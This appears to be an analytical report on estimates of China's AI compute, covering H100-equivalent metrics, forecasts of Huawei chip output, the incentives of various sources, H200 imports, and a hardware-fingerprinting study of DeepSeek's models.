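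The error grows when models are trained with 4-bit numbers, as newer ones already are, according to ChinaTalk. Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, Epoch AI reports, while Huawei's 950 can do 2 quadrillion. The B300 is therefore nearly seven times as fast at 4-bit work, but its H100e rating is only about five times as high. Hopper chips such as the H100 get no faster below 8 bits, so a B300 could do the work of almost seven H100s in 4-bit training, though it counts as only 2.5 H100e. Since American companies have most of the Blackwell chips, such as the B300, counting in H100e makes China look closer to the US than it is.

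Because of memory bandwidth, a Chinese developer that spends most of its compute on generating text for reinforcement learning can be at less of a disadvantage than its H100e total suggests. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

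### Old figures and shared sources

China's stock grows so quickly that counts soon go out of date. At 80% growth a year, a six-month-old count is about 25% too low. ChinaTalk published its supply-side count in April 2026, but much of the data ended in 2025, and some of the smaller chipmakers' figures ended in June of that year. A reader's comment on the article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. The official figure for June 2026 was 2,185 exaflops.

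ChinaTalk's supply-side and demand-side counts both came to about 2.8 million H100e. Their authors worked separately and compared results only at the end, and the supply-side article says the match suggests that "we may be on the right track". But the match is weak evidence, even leaving aside the double counting of idle chips. The demand-side total depends on fleet utilization, which its author could have set anywhere from 10% to 30%. Any value between about 18% and 22% would have put his total within 10% of the supply-side one. If every value in his range was equally likely, he had a one-in-five chance of getting that close, whatever the true stock was.

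Agreement between other estimates can be just as misleading when they share inputs. ChinaTalk's count uses Epoch AI figures, so it would repeat any mistake in them. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both put Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 chips, but both figures depend on SemiAnalysis's estimate of how much Korean memory Huawei could get. If Samsung sold China far fewer memory stacks than SemiAnalysis estimated, both output figures are too high.

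### Who has a reason to shade the numbers?

Chip sellers benefit if people think export controls don't work, which is a reason to discount Jensen Huang's claim that China already has enough compute. Huawei also gains from looking strong, because its customers need to believe it will deliver. Its announced systems and chip targets are better evidence of its ambitions than of its output.

Chinese developers have an incentive to report low compute figures, which make their engineers look clever and attract less attention from American export officials. ChinaTalk allows for this by adding 50% to DeepSeek's disclosed chip-hours, but it offers no measurement to support that number. An American developer asking for tighter export controls has a reason to stress how much its Chinese competitors depend on foreign chips and copied outputs.

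Advocates of controls have a stronger case if Chinese chip production is low, which shows the controls are working, and if smuggling and renting are high, which shows the controls need tightening. Both can be true, but a low estimate of Huawei's output deserves more scrutiny when it comes from someone who wants to keep the controls, as does a high estimate of smuggling from someone who wants new ones.

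The Council on Foreign Relations article argues for keeping the controls, but its conclusion holds even with deliberately high estimates for Huawei, so a bias towards low estimates can't explain it. Its estimate of how much China would benefit from buying H200s is less cautious, and depends on an assumed 3 million exports in 2026.

Officials also have careers and policies to defend. The US Commerce Department enforces chip controls, so it looks more successful if Huawei makes fewer chips, while Chinese ministries and local governments look more successful if their compute totals grow quickly. These incentives don't prove that anybody changed a number, but they do mean that a claim against the speaker's interest, such as an Nvidia executive admitting to large-scale smuggling, would deserve extra weight.

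### How well did earlier forecasts do?

Huawei doesn't publish its chip output, so later estimates are the only available test of earlier forecasts. The table shows both, in chips.

| Source | Date | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 | None |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
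| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The Commerce Department's forecast for 2025 was a quarter of the later estimate. The department may have meant only chips with processor dies made in China, which would exclude the large part of Huawei's output that used dies from TSMC. That would make the forecast more defensible, but it would not measure how many chips China was getting in total.

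Patel and colleagues rejected the official figure at the time, and their own estimate for 2025 was much more accurate. Their forecast for 2026 now looks about five times too low, largely because they didn't expect Huawei to sell 750,000 chips with slower memory.

The Council on Foreign Relations reported SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2025 as 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. That range is hard to reconcile with the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues published for SemiAnalysis three months earlier. The range is close to their forecast for 2026, so somebody may have confused the two years. Either way, the Council's median case for 2025 was half Epoch AI's later estimate, and its range for 2026 includes that estimate.

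Forecasts of legal imports were wrong in the other direction. Early in 2026, one forecaster expected China to acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300s that year (90% interval 150,000 to 600,000), or about 800,000 H100e (375,000 to 1.5 million). The forecaster expected H200s to provide about 60% of the total, or 480,000 chips, and Huawei about 25%.

*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that H200 deliveries were still negligible by July, although Washington had licensed more buyers. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. At an assumed $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, that would be 69,000 to 96,000 H200s, or at most a fifth of the forecast. That range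 is consistent with CNA's report that several Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

China is unlikely to receive many more of these chips by the end of the year. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explaining why that the company had stopped shipping them to China and had left them out of its sales guidance, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

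The forecaster seems to have been right that sellers would want to supply H200s and Chinese companies would want to buy them. More H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong than the forecast expected China to import. The forecaster misjudged Beijing's willingness to let them in. The size of the stockpile is also uncertain, because 600,000 H200s would cost $15 billion even at $25,000 each, over six times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either Nvidia sold most of them at other times or to other buyers, or the sources' number is too high.

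The same forecast put Huawei's contribution at about 200,000 H100e, while Epoch AI now expects 880,000. Smuggled chips and the H200s that did arrive would bring China's 2026 acquisitions to roughly 1.2 million H100e, or about 1.4 million with chips from other Chinese manufacturers. The total may still fall within the forecaster's interval, near the top, even though the forecasts for the two largest components were each off by a factor of more than four, one too low and the other too high. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understood where the chips would come from.

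The Council on Foreign Relations' scenario of 3 million H200s was at least 30 times the number implied by the quarter's sales. The Council also misjudged Beijing's motives when, in December 2025, it called China's refusal to import weaker Nvidia chips "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Nearly a year later, Beijing was still withholding approval for large H200 imports even though Chinese companies were short of compute, so a wish to depend less on American technology now looks like at least part of the reason for the refusal.

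Claims about DeepSeek's hardware have held up better, at least on the type of chip. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800s. In the fingerprint study, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 starting values that had survived in V3, but a B300 could not. The H800 leaves the same fingerprint as the H100 and H200, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. The match therefore supports DeepSeek's account but doesn't rule out the use of banned H100s.

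American officials and reporters had alleged that DeepSeek used Blackwells for V4, but published no technical evidence. The researchers tested 469 rows of parameters from V4-Flash, the smaller version, and a B300 reproduced 445 of them exactly. Their method had also given the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed the hardware. A specially configured AMD chip could leave a similar pattern, but the researchers ruled that out for V4-Flash.

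The match proves only that a Blackwell created V4-Flash's starting values. DeepSeek could have trained the model on a different chip, although switching at that point would be odd. The match also can't show whether DeepSeek smuggled the Blackwells or rented them abroad, which was generally legal at the time. The study's estimate of 3,000 Blackwells (about 7,500 H100e) for the larger V4-Pro is uncertain because it depends on assumptions about the run's length, its efficiency and the amount of training text.

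ChinaTalk's early doubts about training on rented chips now look mistaken. In April it counted about a million rented H100e but said that Chinese companies probably couldn't use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected at the time that this delay shouldn't prevent training, and that restrictions on sending Chinese user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle. Alibaba and ByteDance had reportedly been training their latest models in Southeast Asia, and by November ChinaTalk counted about 1.2 million rented H100e as suitable for frontier training.
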